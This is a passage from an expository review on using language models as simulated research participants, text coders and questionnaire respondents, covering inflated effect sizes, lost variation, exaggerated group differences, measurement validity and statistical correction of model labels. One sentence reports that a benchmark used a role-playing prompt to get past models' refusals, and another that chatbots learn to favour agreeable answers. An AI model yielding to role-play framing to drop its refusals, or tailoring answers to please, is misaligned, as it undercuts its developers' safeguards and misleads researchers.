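GPT-4 was often good at ranking treatments but estimated their effects at about twice the real size, according to Bickley, an economist commenting on the *Nature* study. A correlation would not reveal this overestimate, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. Cui, Li and Zhou's simulations also tended to produce larger effects than the human studies.

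The error can lead researchers to recruit too few participants. Bickley suggests that simulations could supplement the small pilot studies run before expensive experiments. Researchers use pilots partly to estimate how many participants the full study needs, which is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. If the true difference between two groups is 0.2 standard deviations and the simulation gives 0.4, the researcher will recruit about 100 people per group when the study needs about 400. The smaller study would detect the true effect less than 30% of the time, and the researcher might then abandon a correct theory.

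Newer models may do better. In Hoq and Weninger's experiment, the AI label explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's accuracy ratings, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and 16.8% for Llama 3.2, a very small model from Meta. The label changed the ratings of all three models tested, so a researcher who looked only for a significant effect would have reached the same conclusion with each.

The comparison of headlines by political slant gave a similar ranking of the models. People rated headlines that favoured their own side about 0.50 points higher than headlines that favoured the other side. The gap was 0.43 for GPT-5.2 and 0.18 for Gemma 2, a small Google model, and Llama showed none. GPT-5.2 came close to the human result, but this was one experiment, with personas and headlines of a kind common in its training text. It doesn't establish that the inflation found across Hewitt and colleagues'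 70 experiments has gone.

Another approach is to train the model on human answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues did this in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, using 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. In studies the model had not seen, fine-tuning brought its predictions 36% closer to the distribution of human answers. Zhu and colleagues instead used a sample of human answers to correct the simulated effects. The corrected estimates were much more accurate, but when the sample was a quarter of the human data, they were almost no more accurate than estimates from that sample alone.

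### Too little variation

Simulated participants often disagree with one another much less than people do when given the same question. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) found this in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, where they used GPT-3.5 to simulate participants in studies from Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories had repeated well-known psychology experiments. Simulated participants who barely differ cannot be used to test a theory about why people differ.

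Lost variation also distorts tests of average effects, because psychologists usually express an effect relative to how much people vary. If a treatment raises agreement by 0.3 points on a seven-point scale and people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standardised effect is 0.2, and a study with 100 people in each condition would probably miss it. If the model's answers rise by the same 0.3 points but have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the standardised effect is 0.6, and the same test would give a highly significant result. The simulation would then match the average shift exactly but mislead researchers about whether a study with people would detect it. This may explain some of the inflated effects and false positives in the larger comparisons.

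Statistical significance is also less informative here because researchers can create as many simulated participants as their budget allows, and with enough of them almost any difference becomes significant. The test then shows that the model responds differently to the two prompts, but people may not show the same difference.

Richer personas and better prompts recover some of the variation. When Zhu and colleagues added personas, the spread of individual answers moved much closer to the human spread in two of their three experiments and hardly changed in the third. In group discussions, simulated advisors disagreed slightly more than human ones about the epidemic (a variance of 0.178 against 0.142), but less in the other two experiments. Judging by the transcripts, one reason may be that in the experiment on the military incident, the simulated advisors focused on the phrase "without further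 information" and agreed to wait and find out more, so the number of deaths mattered less to them.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that language models match human survey answers much more closely when asked for the probability of each answer than when each simulated person gives one answer. Their July 2026 benchmark tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on ten questions from the American General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. They compared the simulated and human distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. On the General Social Survey, the divergence was 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 with probabilities. On the World Values Survey, it fell from 0.23–0.38 to about 0.04 for the models that reliably returned usable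 probabilities. Asking for probabilities is therefore the better choice for a researcher interested only in the overall distribution.

### Groups as outsiders see them

A model can match a population's overall distribution of answers and still make serious errors about the groups within it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found that when a model speaks as a member of a group, its answers tend to resemble what outsiders think members would say. One likely reason is that outsiders write much of the text about a group, and a text rarely states who wrote it. Wang and colleagues also found, as did Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, that models fail to capture the diversity of real answers.

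Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured how far models exaggerate the link between identity and opinion. They used eta squared, the share of variation in answers explained by group membership. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% in the simulations. For confidence in banks, the human figure was 1.5% and the simulated figure reached 67%.

Lost variation alone could explain part of such a gap. When two equal-sized groups have averages half a point apart, eta squared is about 6% if the standard deviation within each group is 1, and 50% if it is 0.25. But the models also exaggerated the differences between group averages. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the typical difference between groups was 2.3 times the human one on the American survey and 2.5 times on the international one. On one question about whether government or individuals should be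 responsible for providing for people, answers differed between education levels by under 5 percentage points among real people and by 74 points in the simulation.

Critics often complain that models flatten groups, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng present their result as the opposite. The two findings are compatible because a model can make the members of each group too alike and the groups too different, and both errors make a stereotype look like data.

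The larger model, Sonnet, exaggerated the role of demographics more than the smaller Haiku did. The models also predicted individuals' answers no better than a simple lookup table. Chen, Zhu and Zheng built the table from half of the human data, and it gives the most common answer among people with the same demographic profile. On the American questions, it predicted a person's exact answer 58.9% of the time, and the best model equalled it. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time and the best model 27.7%. Researchers who have the human data to build such a table do not need the simulation to predict individual answers.

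These results apply to personas made of demographic facts, so they do not refute Park's interview-based agents, which were built from far more information. But recent tests of digital twins are discouraging. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a study in which the twins did not reproduce the views of the people they were modelled on. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, a Pew Research Center report, used digital twins to recreate opinion polls. The simulated polls estimated public opinion poorly and were especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, the same team reports that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal.

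The *Nature* study is more favourable on this point. GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups, with some differences in accuracy in favour of white and Republican samples. Pew looked at what share of a group holds an opinion, while Hewitt and colleagues looked at how much a message changes the group's answers. A model can therefore misjudge a group's initial opinions but still correctly predict the direction in which a message will shift them.

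A simulation that correctly predicts a treatment's average effect may still not predict who responds most. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal characteristic to see whether the characteristic changed the treatment's effect. The results from people and the simulation agreed in 91 combinations (84%), and in all 91 neither showed a significant difference. The simulation missed all six significant differences found in people and showed eleven that people did not.

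### Which hypotheses the results bear on

The comparisons test different kinds of claim, and success on one does not carry over to the next.

| Study | Direction of effect | Size | Spread of answers | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-4 | Ranks treatments well | About twice too large | | Broadly accurate, some gaps |
| Cui, Li and Zhou | Most main effects right, but false effects where people show none | Too large | | Weaker on interactions, race and gender |
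| Chen, Hu and Lu | 78% of outcomes right | | | Weaker on topics such as ethnicity |
| Hoq and Weninger, GPT-5.2 | Right | Close to human | | Close to human on political slant |
| Chen, Zhu and Zheng, Claude and Llama | | | Close overall if the model gives probabilities | Differences strongly exaggerated |
| Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o | Five of six group effects | Needs human data to correct | Mixed | Real differences missed |

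Simulated participants are most useful for hypotheses about the direction of an average effect. Even then, they are better for choosing which treatments to test on people, as Zhu and colleagues recommend, than for testing the treatments themselves. Bickley reports that GPT-4's forecasts were most accurate when combined with human ones, which also suggests using the model to supplement human forecasters.

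Many theories in social psychology predict differences between groups. Social role theory predicts differences between men and women, and the theory about rice farming predicts differences between regions. A model that exaggerates group differences would tend to confirm such theories whether or not they were true. Chen, Zhu and Zheng paired each question in their international data with each demographic characteristic. In 28% of all pairs, the real gap between groups was 10 points or less while Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a gap of at least 25. For Haiku and the larger Llama model, the figure was as high as 41%.

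## The objection that a model's output is not a psychological construct

A simulation can reproduce a human result without containing anything like the attitude or emotion that the theory uses to explain it. Critics object that researchers keep overlooking this. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, call the hasty and unjustified use of language models "GPTology". This includes using them to replace human participants or as a one-size-fits-all method of analysing text. They compare it with the early years of brain scanning, when some researchers published nonsensical but statistically significant results. One team mocked the practice by scanning a dead salmon and reporting apparent brain activity. Abdurahman and colleagues do not oppose using language models in psychology, but they want researchers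 to justify each use.

Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, uses the term "measurement phantoms" for statistical regularities in a model's output that researchers mistake for psychological phenomena. In one of his examples, a 2024 study of moral dilemmas reported that GPT models preferred to save more lives and to save humans over animals. When Oh and Demberg (2025) changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. This sensitivity to labels makes it hard to call what the original study measured a moral value.

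### A sound instrument and a sound design

Lin argues that a study of this kind has to meet the standards of both psychometrics and causal inference, a combination he calls a dual-validity framework. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, deals with what a score means and supplies the kinds of evidence that Messick listed. Causal inference deals with which conclusions about cause and effect a study justifies.

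Suppose a researcher tests a theory of conformity by telling a model that everyone agrees with a statement and then asking for its opinion. The causal tradition requires four checks:

- **Internal validity:** did the added sentence cause the change in the answers? If the researcher ran the two versions at different temperatures, or made one prompt much longer, something else may have caused it.
- **Construct validity of the cause and the effect:** does the sentence amount to social pressure? People conform partly to protect their status and avoid exclusion. The sentence may do no more than make words of agreement more probable.
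- **Statistical conclusion validity:** does the analysis support the claim? It does not if the researcher counts a thousand replies from one model as a thousand participants.
- **External validity:** does the effect hold for other prompts, other models and, if the theory is about people, for people?

Lin wants both traditions because the model's reply is often both the measurement of the construct and the outcome of the experiment. An unreliable measure therefore ruins the experiment, and a flawed experiment can make a worthless measure look good.

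Reliability also limits the correlation that a validity study can find. The observed correlation between two measures equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.40 when a model answers it, even a perfect relation with a perfectly measured criterion would appear as a correlation of √0.40, or about 0.63. For comparison, people's scores on a current personality inventory have a reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks. But high reliability does not make a score meaningful. Lin's example is a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which gives the same maximum reading every time.

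How much evidence a researcher needs depends on the claim. Lin asks for the least when researchers use a model as a tool for coding text, more when they describe the model itself, more again when they use it to simulate people, and the most when they claim that its internal workings explain human thought. Social psychologists mostly draw three inferences from model output, and each needs its own evidence. They infer a writer's state from the label a model gives the text, a trait of the model from its questionnaire answers, and a fact about people from the model's behaviour.

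### From a label to the writer's state

When a model labels a post as anxious, the label describes the writer's anxiety, so the objection that programs have no feelings does not apply. The doubt is whether the post shows what the writer felt. Brady and colleagues found that readers of tweets overestimated how outraged the writers had felt, and a model can make the same mistake.

Abdurahman and colleagues tested this inference with essays whose writers had also filled in questionnaires on their values, politics, cultural orientation, moral judgments and enjoyment of hard thinking. They used ChatGPT and a simpler method to infer each writer's questionnaire scores from the essay alone. The simpler method uses a small language model to compare an essay with the wording of the questionnaire items. When the researchers prompted ChatGPT for the construct score directly, it did much worse than the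 simpler method (a difference of 2.25 standard deviations). When they had it predict the answer to each item and then added up the answers, they could no longer detect a difference, although the estimate was very imprecise.

The two conditions used the same essays and self-reports and differed only in how they named the construct. The questionnaire's items probably tied the model's output more closely to what psychologists mean by the construct. A team that had tried only the direct prompt might have concluded that essays contain little information about their authors.

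The same researchers also tested whether a language model could serve as an all-purpose coder. They had GPT-3.5 label 2,983 social media posts for types of moral language and compared the labels with those of trained coders. With instructions alone, its F1 was 0.22, below the 0.27 of LIWC's word lists and far below the 0.48 of a fine-tuned BERT model. Its odds of finding moral content in a post were more than ten times the human coders'. Fine-tuning on the same examples as BERT raised GPT-3.5's F1 to 0.53, the best result. The model could therefore do the task, but not without fine-tuning, which hurried researchers skip. Newer models probably need less help, but even close agreement with coders can come from surface cues.

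### From a model's questionnaire answers to a trait of the model

Some researchers give models the same questionnaires that psychologists give people. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) gave several openly available models, mostly relatives of BERT, questionnaires on personality, values, moral norms and beliefs about gender. They used each model to compute the probability that each answer option followed from the questionnaire item, then combined the probabilities into scores, so the models did not write answers. Most of the English-language models came out as agreeable, extraverted and low in neuroticism. They also scored higher on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do.

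Lin argues that a high agreeableness score does not show that a language model is agreeable, because changing the respondent changes what the score can mean. A person who agrees with "I worry about the future" has a future, a lasting self and a body that reacts to threats, and nobody has established any of these for a language model. He also cites models that agreed both that they were extraverts and that they were introverts. Chatbots learn during training that people prefer agreeable answers, so a high score may reflect a tendency to say yes.

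Correct answers can also mislead. Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave models stories in which a character commits a faux pas and asked whether the character had known better. A Llama 2 model beat both GPT-4 and the human participants, but it favoured the answer that the character had not known, which was correct in the original test. When the researchers added stories that implied the character did know, the model did not adjust its answers.

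#### Traits as a metaphor

Pellert and colleagues anticipated much of this objection. They write that models acquire traits "metaphorically speaking", because the texts they learn from contain the values, beliefs and biases of countless authors. On this account, a trait is a regularity the model has picked up from text. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, likewise holds that researchers can use psychometric tests to characterise a model's behaviour under a given prompt, and to compare models, without assuming that the models have traits in the human sense.

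For the metaphor to be useful, a model's score should predict what it does elsewhere. The evidence Lin reviews is mixed. One model scored low on extraversion and then wrote highly extraverted replies to open-ended scenarios. Chatbots' scores on personality questionnaires correlated only weakly with how users perceived them in conversation, except for agreeableness. In simulations of Milgram's obedience experiments, where an authority tells participants to give electric shocks, models prompted to be highly agreeable refused much earlier than models with no personality prompt. Lin treats this as the reverse of what a theory of agreeableness would predict.

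Some studies do find that a model's test scores match its other output. In a story-writing task, models that played assigned personalities gave questionnaire answers consistent with those personalities, and human raters recognised the traits in the stories to varying degrees. Ma and colleagues (2025) replaced self-report with a test of whether a model associates 5,000 neutral words with positive or negative feeling, and the scores correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of the text it generated. That is a strong correlation, but both measures reflect how positively a model uses words. It shows that a model's habits carry over from one language task to another, but not that the model has a disposition.

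Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *AI Psychometrics*, report the most favourable figures. They used the technology acceptance model, a theory that people take up a technology when they find it useful and easy to use. Thirteen questionnaire items about Amazon's product recommendations covered usefulness, ease of use and the intention to keep buying. They collected answers from 248 people and ran the questionnaire 500 times on each of four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Answers to items on the same scale correlated as they should in every model except Llama 2. Usefulness and ease of use together explained 44% of the variation in purchase intention for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-3.5, compared with 60% for people. Li and colleagues count this as predictive validity.

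The design makes these figures hard to interpret. The models gave nearly the same answers on every run, so the researchers started each run with a random answer to a random question and had the model answer the rest with its earlier answers in view. The items will therefore correlate even if the model is merely keeping its answers consistent with the first one. Lin warns about this kind of consistency and cites an earlier version of the study as an example of good statistics that leave open what the score refers to. The similar wording of items on the same scale may add to the effect. The outcome measure is also weak, since purchase intention consists of four more items on the same questionnaire, and nobody bought anything.

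Among people, the coefficient linking ease of use to purchase intention was 0.65, and the one for usefulness was 0.22. All four models reversed this order, with 0.30 to 0.46 for usefulness and 0.11 to 0.30 for ease of use. Li and colleagues treat the result as a match because every coefficient was positive and statistically significant. But a shop that relied on GPT-4o would focus on improving usefulness, even though ease of use had the stronger link to purchase intention among people.

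#### What the metaphor concedes

Treating traits as a metaphor drops most of the claims that critics object to. Pellert and colleagues call the models "mere prediction machines", and acknowledge that several of their assumptions are untested and that researchers still have to establish how a model's traits affect its behaviour in applications. Used as a metaphor, "agreeable" summarises how one version of a model, given one prompt, responds to a set of items. Such summaries can be useful. For example, a researcher who plans to use a model as a coder or a simulated participant would like to know beforehand that it leans towards one moral outlook. But describing a model as agreeable provides no evidence about agreeableness in people, and findings about agreeable people cannot be assumed to apply to the model.

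Even if we treat a questionnaire score only as a description, it can be unclear whether it describes the model itself. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often refuse to answer human questionnaires, so it uses a role-playing prompt to get past the refusals. The answers may then describe the role as much as the model.

Pellert and colleagues start with human questionnaires because psychologists have already validated them on people. Lin would instead develop computational analogues, which keep a construct's role in a theory without assuming a human mechanism. An analogue of anxiety might be a pattern of hesitation, expressions of uncertainty and negative language, with no claim about fear. Some evidence supports Lin's approach. Human personality questionnaires tend to lose their usual structure when models answer them, but a method that inferred models' values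 from their free writing largely recovered the structure that psychologists find in human values.

### From a model's behaviour to a fact about people

Users of simulated participants need the stronger claim that what a model does under some condition tells them what people would do. Abdurahman and colleagues tested one common way of supporting this claim. They gave GPT-3.5 a new questionnaire on moral values 1,000 times, at the settings that produced the most varied answers, and compared the results with those of 3,902 people from 19 populations. The variance of the model's answers was 43 to 121 times smaller. The correlations between moral values also looked quite different from the human ones, which counts against Dillion and colleagues' (2023) suggestion that researchers could check whether a model's answers fit the expected nomological network.

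Both results follow largely from prompting one model many times, which, as Abdurahman and colleagues point out, is like asking one participant the same question many times. In a human sample, loyalty and authority correlate because people who value one tend to value the other. Across 1,000 replies from one model, the only differences left to correlate are random fluctuations. Small variance is a serious problem only if the replies are supposed to represent a population. If the aim is to describe the model, small variance is welcome because it means that the answers are stable.

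Personas put some of the differences back, but they leave another problem, which Gui and Toubia (2023) found in a simulated market. They told a model that a product cost $8 instead of $5 and asked whether a customer would buy it. People in an experiment would react to the higher price, but the model also seemed to infer that competitors' and past prices were higher, as they usually are when a product costs more. The simulated customers therefore became more likely to buy as the price began to rise. Specifying competitors' prices in the prompt made the model focus too much on them. Telling the model about the experiment restored a sensible demand curve but changed the situation, because real customers do not know that someone is varying the price.

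How much the objection matters depends on the theory. Aher and colleagues (2023) found that simulated participants reproduced people's behaviour in bargaining games and in Milgram's experiments, but not the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the average of many people's guesses is often very accurate. That effect requires people to make different mistakes, and the simulated participants' mistakes were not independent.

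### "We are" and "They are"

A study of 77 language models shows how the three inferences can be conflated. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, started from social identity theory, which holds that people who think of themselves as members of a group tend to favour that group (the ingroup) and distrust others (outgroups). In the experiments behind the theory, even trivial groupings, such as a preference for the painter Klee over Kandinsky, produced favouritism.

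The researchers had each model complete 1,000 sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are". They discarded very short or repetitive sentences, which generally removed 40 to 70% of the output. A classifier trained on tweets labelled each remaining sentence as positive, neutral or negative. If the "We are" sentences were positive more often than the "They are" sentences, the researchers counted this as ingroup solidarity. If the "They are" sentences were negative more often, they counted this as outgroup hostility. They adjusted for sentence length and variety of vocabulary, and ten other ways of scoring sentiment gave broadly similar results.

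Of the 56 models that could simply continue the two words, all but four showed solidarity and all but six showed hostility. To get a human baseline, Hu and colleagues applied the same procedure to sentences from four large collections of web text that developers use to train models. They also analysed real conversations between people and chatbots. The table shows how much the odds rose in each case.

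| Source of the sentences | "We are" positive, compared with "They are" | "They are" negative, compared with "We are" |
|---|---|---|
| Models continuing the two words | +93% | +115% |
| Web text written by people | +68% | +70% |
| GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ models, as released | +86% | +83% |
| The same models after fine-tuning on partisan tweets | +361% | +550% |
| Chatbots in real conversations | +80% | +57% |
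| Users in real conversations | +86% | +158% |

These are changes in odds, so they look larger than the differences in percentages. If 30% of the "They are" sentences were positive, a 93% rise in the odds would make 45% of the "We are" sentences positive.

#### What it shows about models

The fine-tuning results are good causal evidence about models. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. When they repeated this without any of the positive sentences about "us" or the negative ones about "them", the model's bias fell to about its level before fine-tuning, or below. The researchers controlled the training text, so they could attribute the change to it.

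The claim that chatbots are less biased than raw models is less secure. Chatbots tended to give repetitive answers to the bare prompt, so Hu and colleagues gave them a longer prompt that included a random sentence from the web as context. The chatbots therefore differed from the raw models in both training and prompt, which is a confound in Lin's sense. The few models that could handle both prompts gave mixed results, and one became more biased with the longer prompt. In a cleaner comparison between models with and without instruction training, the instruction-trained models showed less hostility but no less solidarity.

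Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with five newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 3, and again found a consistent tendency to favour "us". GPT-4.1 rated the hostility of every sentence from 0 to 100, with an average error of 12.6 points against human ratings. The five models' average scores ranged only from 45 to 64, so their ranking deserves little trust. Prama and colleagues explain that "bias" in their title means that the sentences would suggest bias if a person had written them, and they call construct validity an open question.

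#### What it cannot show about people

Even as a measure of text, sentiment is a rough stand-in for solidarity. In one of Hu and colleagues' own examples, the classifier marked a sentence in which "we" apologise for an inconvenience as negative, so a company's apology counted as a lack of group feeling. "They" may also refer to things, or to people who are not an outgroup. Hu and colleagues accept that their measure simplifies a complex phenomenon. They argue that the chatbot conversations strengthen its construct validity, but they scored those conversations using the same opening words and the same classifier. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, agreement between such similar methods is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

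Social identity theory holds that people favour their own group because they identify with it and want it to compare well with others. The models in the main study had no group to belong to. Their favouritism may instead come from their training text, in which people and companies often write "we are" to present themselves and "they are" to complain. A model trained on such text would favour "we" whether or not social identity theory was true, so its sentences cannot help a researcher choose between the two explanations.

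The table's figures for web text and users' messages do come from people. They are evidence of how people write, and researchers could have obtained them without running a model. But nobody knows who wrote the sentences or which groups the writers identified with, so these figures do not test the theory's explanation either.

Hu and colleagues also discuss what their fine-tuning experiment might imply for people. If one were to treat the models "as proxies for social media users", they write, the result would suggest that showing people fewer posts that praise their own side or attack the other could reduce political hostility. This suggestion depends on whether the models are good proxies. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reproduce the text it is trained on, so a model trained on fewer hostile sentences will write fewer. But a person whose feed changes keeps the same party, friends and memories,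 and may resent the change. The suggestion is still worth testing by altering what randomly chosen users see and asking them afterwards how they feel about the other side.

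## The case for pairing model output with human data

Some researchers accept most of the critics' points but still want to use models. They treat model output as a cheap, flawed substitute for a trained coder's label or a participant's answer, and correct it with a human sample. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) call model predictions "potentially informative observations" and keep human subjects as the gold standard.

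### Resemblance and correction

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, contrast two ways of defending a study that uses simulated participants. One is the heuristic approach, in which researchers run some studies on both people and a model, find that the results look alike, and then use the model alone in related studies. The results may look alike because the same effects reach significance, because effect sizes correlate, or because readers cannot tell the model's answers from people's. One team found that GPT models reproduced the main patterns of human play in trust games, and argued that researchers could therefore use the models to study human trust more broadly.

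In the other approach, statistical calibration, researchers collect human and model answers to the same questions within the study. They estimate the model's error from these pairs and correct the result for it. They don't have to show that the model resembles people, because a poor model makes the corrected estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Hullman and colleagues object that a model whose output resembled human data in past studies may not match it in the next one. In a blog post about the work, *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), Hullman compares relying on this resemblance to presenting a result as causal without trying to meet the usual conditions for a causal claim. The human benchmark can also be unreliable. If the original study was small, its result is partly noise, so matching it is weak evidence that the model is accurate.

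Hullman and colleagues see a place for uncorrected simulations in exploration, when researchers are choosing which hypotheses to test on people. But even there, they warn that many effects in social science are small, so a slight bias in the model can lead researchers to pursue effects that don't exist. In one set of simulated social situations, such as bargaining over a mug, the model got the direction right for 10 of 12 relationships, and the two it missed were among the smaller effects.

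The contrast also applies to coding text. A researcher who reports an F1 of 0.80 on a human-coded sample and then analyses the model's labels without correcting them is relying on the labels' resemblance to human coding. When a reader of the blog post asked about rating empathy in transcripts, Hullman replied that the same conditions apply.

### Why accurate labels can give a wrong answer

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether outrage in posts rises with some predictor Z, such as the writer's number of followers. Let Y be the score that trained coders would give a post, and let e be the model's error, so that the model's score is Y + e. If the researcher had the coders' scores for every post, the slope of the regression line would be

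Cov(Z, Y) / Var(Z)

Here Var(Z), the variance, measures how much Z varies, and Cov(Z, Y), the covariance, measures how far Z and Y rise and fall together. With the model's scores in place of the coders', the slope becomes

Cov(Z, Y + e) / Var(Z) = Cov(Z, Y) / Var(Z) + Cov(Z, e) / Var(Z)

The last term is the bias. It is zero if the model's errors are unrelated to Z, however large they are. If the errors rise or fall with Z, they are called differential, and the slope is biased even when the errors average to zero over the whole sample.

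An invented example shows how large the problem can be. Two groups of users, A and B, write equally many posts, and trained coders would mark 30% of each group's posts as outraged. A model finds 90% of the outraged posts in both groups. It also wrongly flags 5% of the remaining posts in group A and 15% in group B, perhaps because people in group B swear more when joking.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
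| Outraged posts that the model flags | 90% of 30% = 27% | 90% of 30% = 27% |
| Other posts that the model flags | 5% of 70% = 3.5% | 15% of 70% = 10.5% |
| Rate of outrage the model reports | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Labels that are right | 93.5% | 86.5% |

The model labels about 90% of all posts correctly, but its labels show a 7-point gap between groups that do not differ. The formula gives the same figure. If Z is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, Cov(Z, e) / Var(Z) is the difference between the groups' average errors, 7.5 − 0.5 = 7 points.

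A larger sample makes the false gap look more certain. With 10,000 posts per group, the standard error of the gap (its typical sampling error) is about 0.7 points, so the gap is ten standard errors from zero. A researcher whose theory predicted more outrage in group B would take this as conclusive evidence for the theory.

Equal error rates are safer, but they still distort the result. Suppose 30% of posts in one group and 40% in the other express outrage, and in both groups the model misses 10% of the outraged posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The measured rates will be 34% and 42%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. With yes-or-no labels, a model can only err upwards on posts without outrage and downwards on posts with it, so its errors depend on the true answer and pull the two rates together.

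Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, analyze the case where the model's score is the predictor, as in a study of whether outraged posts attract more likes. Random errors in the score usually weaken the estimated relation. But if the model scores jokes as outrage, and jokes attract likes, outrage will appear to attract likes even if it doesn't.

They also prove that high accuracy cannot rule such biases out. Even if the model's scores were known to always fall within a small distance of the human scores, this would only limit the size of the bias, and some patterns of small errors would still distort the estimate. A model is safe to use uncorrected in every analysis only if it reproduces the human measurement for every text. Even a small bias can matter in social psychology, where an effect may be as small as the 2 to 3% rise in next-day outrage that Brady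 and colleagues found.

Hullman and colleagues show how badly this can go by citing a 2024 simulation by Egami and others, in *Using large language model annotations for the social sciences*. Egami's team put labels that were 90% accurate, as in the invented example, straight into a regression. The estimate was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of 95%. Because the researchers controlled the errors, the simulation shows what can happen with accurate labels, but not how often it does.

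### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found differential errors in real data. They used 2,407 interviews from Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews, answer by answer. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 apply 19 of the codes. The prompts were careful by the standards of the time. Each one defined the code, gave four worked examples, and instructed the model to explain its label.

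GPT-3.5 agreed with the sociologists on 91% of labels, but its average F1 was only 0.41. High agreement was easy because any given code was absent from most answers. GPT-3.5 applied most codes too often, and it overused some far more than others. Secular aspirations, such as living with dignity, were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as common in GPT-3.5's.

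The researchers then tested whether the models' errors were related to the speaker's characteristics, including refugee status, education, sex and household income, and found that they were for many of the codes. One code marked low ambitions for a child's education. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed such ambitions significantly more often than hosts. With GPT-3.5's labels, the coefficient for refugee status changed sign and was no longer significant. GPT-3.5's labels also indicated that parents had low ambitions significantly more often when the eldest child was a boy, but the sociologists' labels gave no evidence of this.

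One real difference therefore disappeared and a false one appeared, so a study of how displacement affects parents' hopes would have reached the wrong conclusion about both.

The models are old, and the task was hard because the interviews were machine-translated into English and were about people who seldom appear in training text. Current models would probably make fewer errors. But the formula depends on which cases a model gets wrong, and newer models can still err differently for different groups. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated demographic differences in the simulated surveys of Chen, Zhu and Zheng.

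### Subtracting the error

In the invented example, the researcher can correct the result by having coders read 200 randomly chosen posts from each group. The model has labelled these posts too, so the researcher can subtract its label from the coder's for each post and average the differences. The expected average is −0.5 percentage points for group A and −7.5 for group B. Adding these to the model's rates removes the false gap, giving 30% in both groups.

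Any one sample of 200 will give slightly different figures, so the corrected gap has a standard error. It has two sources. One is the model's rate, which rests on 10,000 posts per group and hardly varies. The other is the estimated error, which rests on only 200. For each group, the squared standard error is

(variance of the differences) / 200 + (variance of the model's labels) / 10,000

The differences between the human and model labels have a variance of 0.065 in group A and 0.129 in group B, and the model's labels have variances of 0.212 and 0.234. Dividing each variance by its number of labels and adding the results gives about 0.0010, so the standard error is 0.032, or 3.2 points. With the 400 human labels alone, the variance is 0.21 in each group, and the standard error is √(0.42 / 200), or 4.6 points.

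The corrected estimate is more precise because the human and model labels differ on few posts, so the differences vary less than the labels themselves. Without the model, the researcher would need about 410 coded posts per group instead of 200 to reach a standard error of 3.2 points. If the true gap is 7 points, a study with that standard error would find a significant difference about 60% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for a study with a standard error of 4.6.

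This arithmetic is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a method Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues present in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They call the average gap between model and human labels the rectifier. They also show how to build rectifiers for medians and regression coefficients, and their method assumes nothing about the model's accuracy. As they acknowledge, the idea is older, and survey statisticians call the version for averages the difference estimator.

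Ludwig and colleagues describe a correction for regressions that use a model's labels. The researcher regresses the labels on Z in the large sample, then regresses the model's errors, e, on Z in the human-coded sample. The second slope directly estimates Cov(Z, e) / Var(Z), and the researcher subtracts it from the first.

Plain correction can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. This happens when the model's labels are so poor that the differences between human and model labels vary more than the human labels do. Suppose the true rate is again 30%, but the model finds only 60% of the outraged posts and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. The model is then right 67% of the time, and plain correction makes the standard error about 24% larger than with the human labels alone, even with unlimited model labels.

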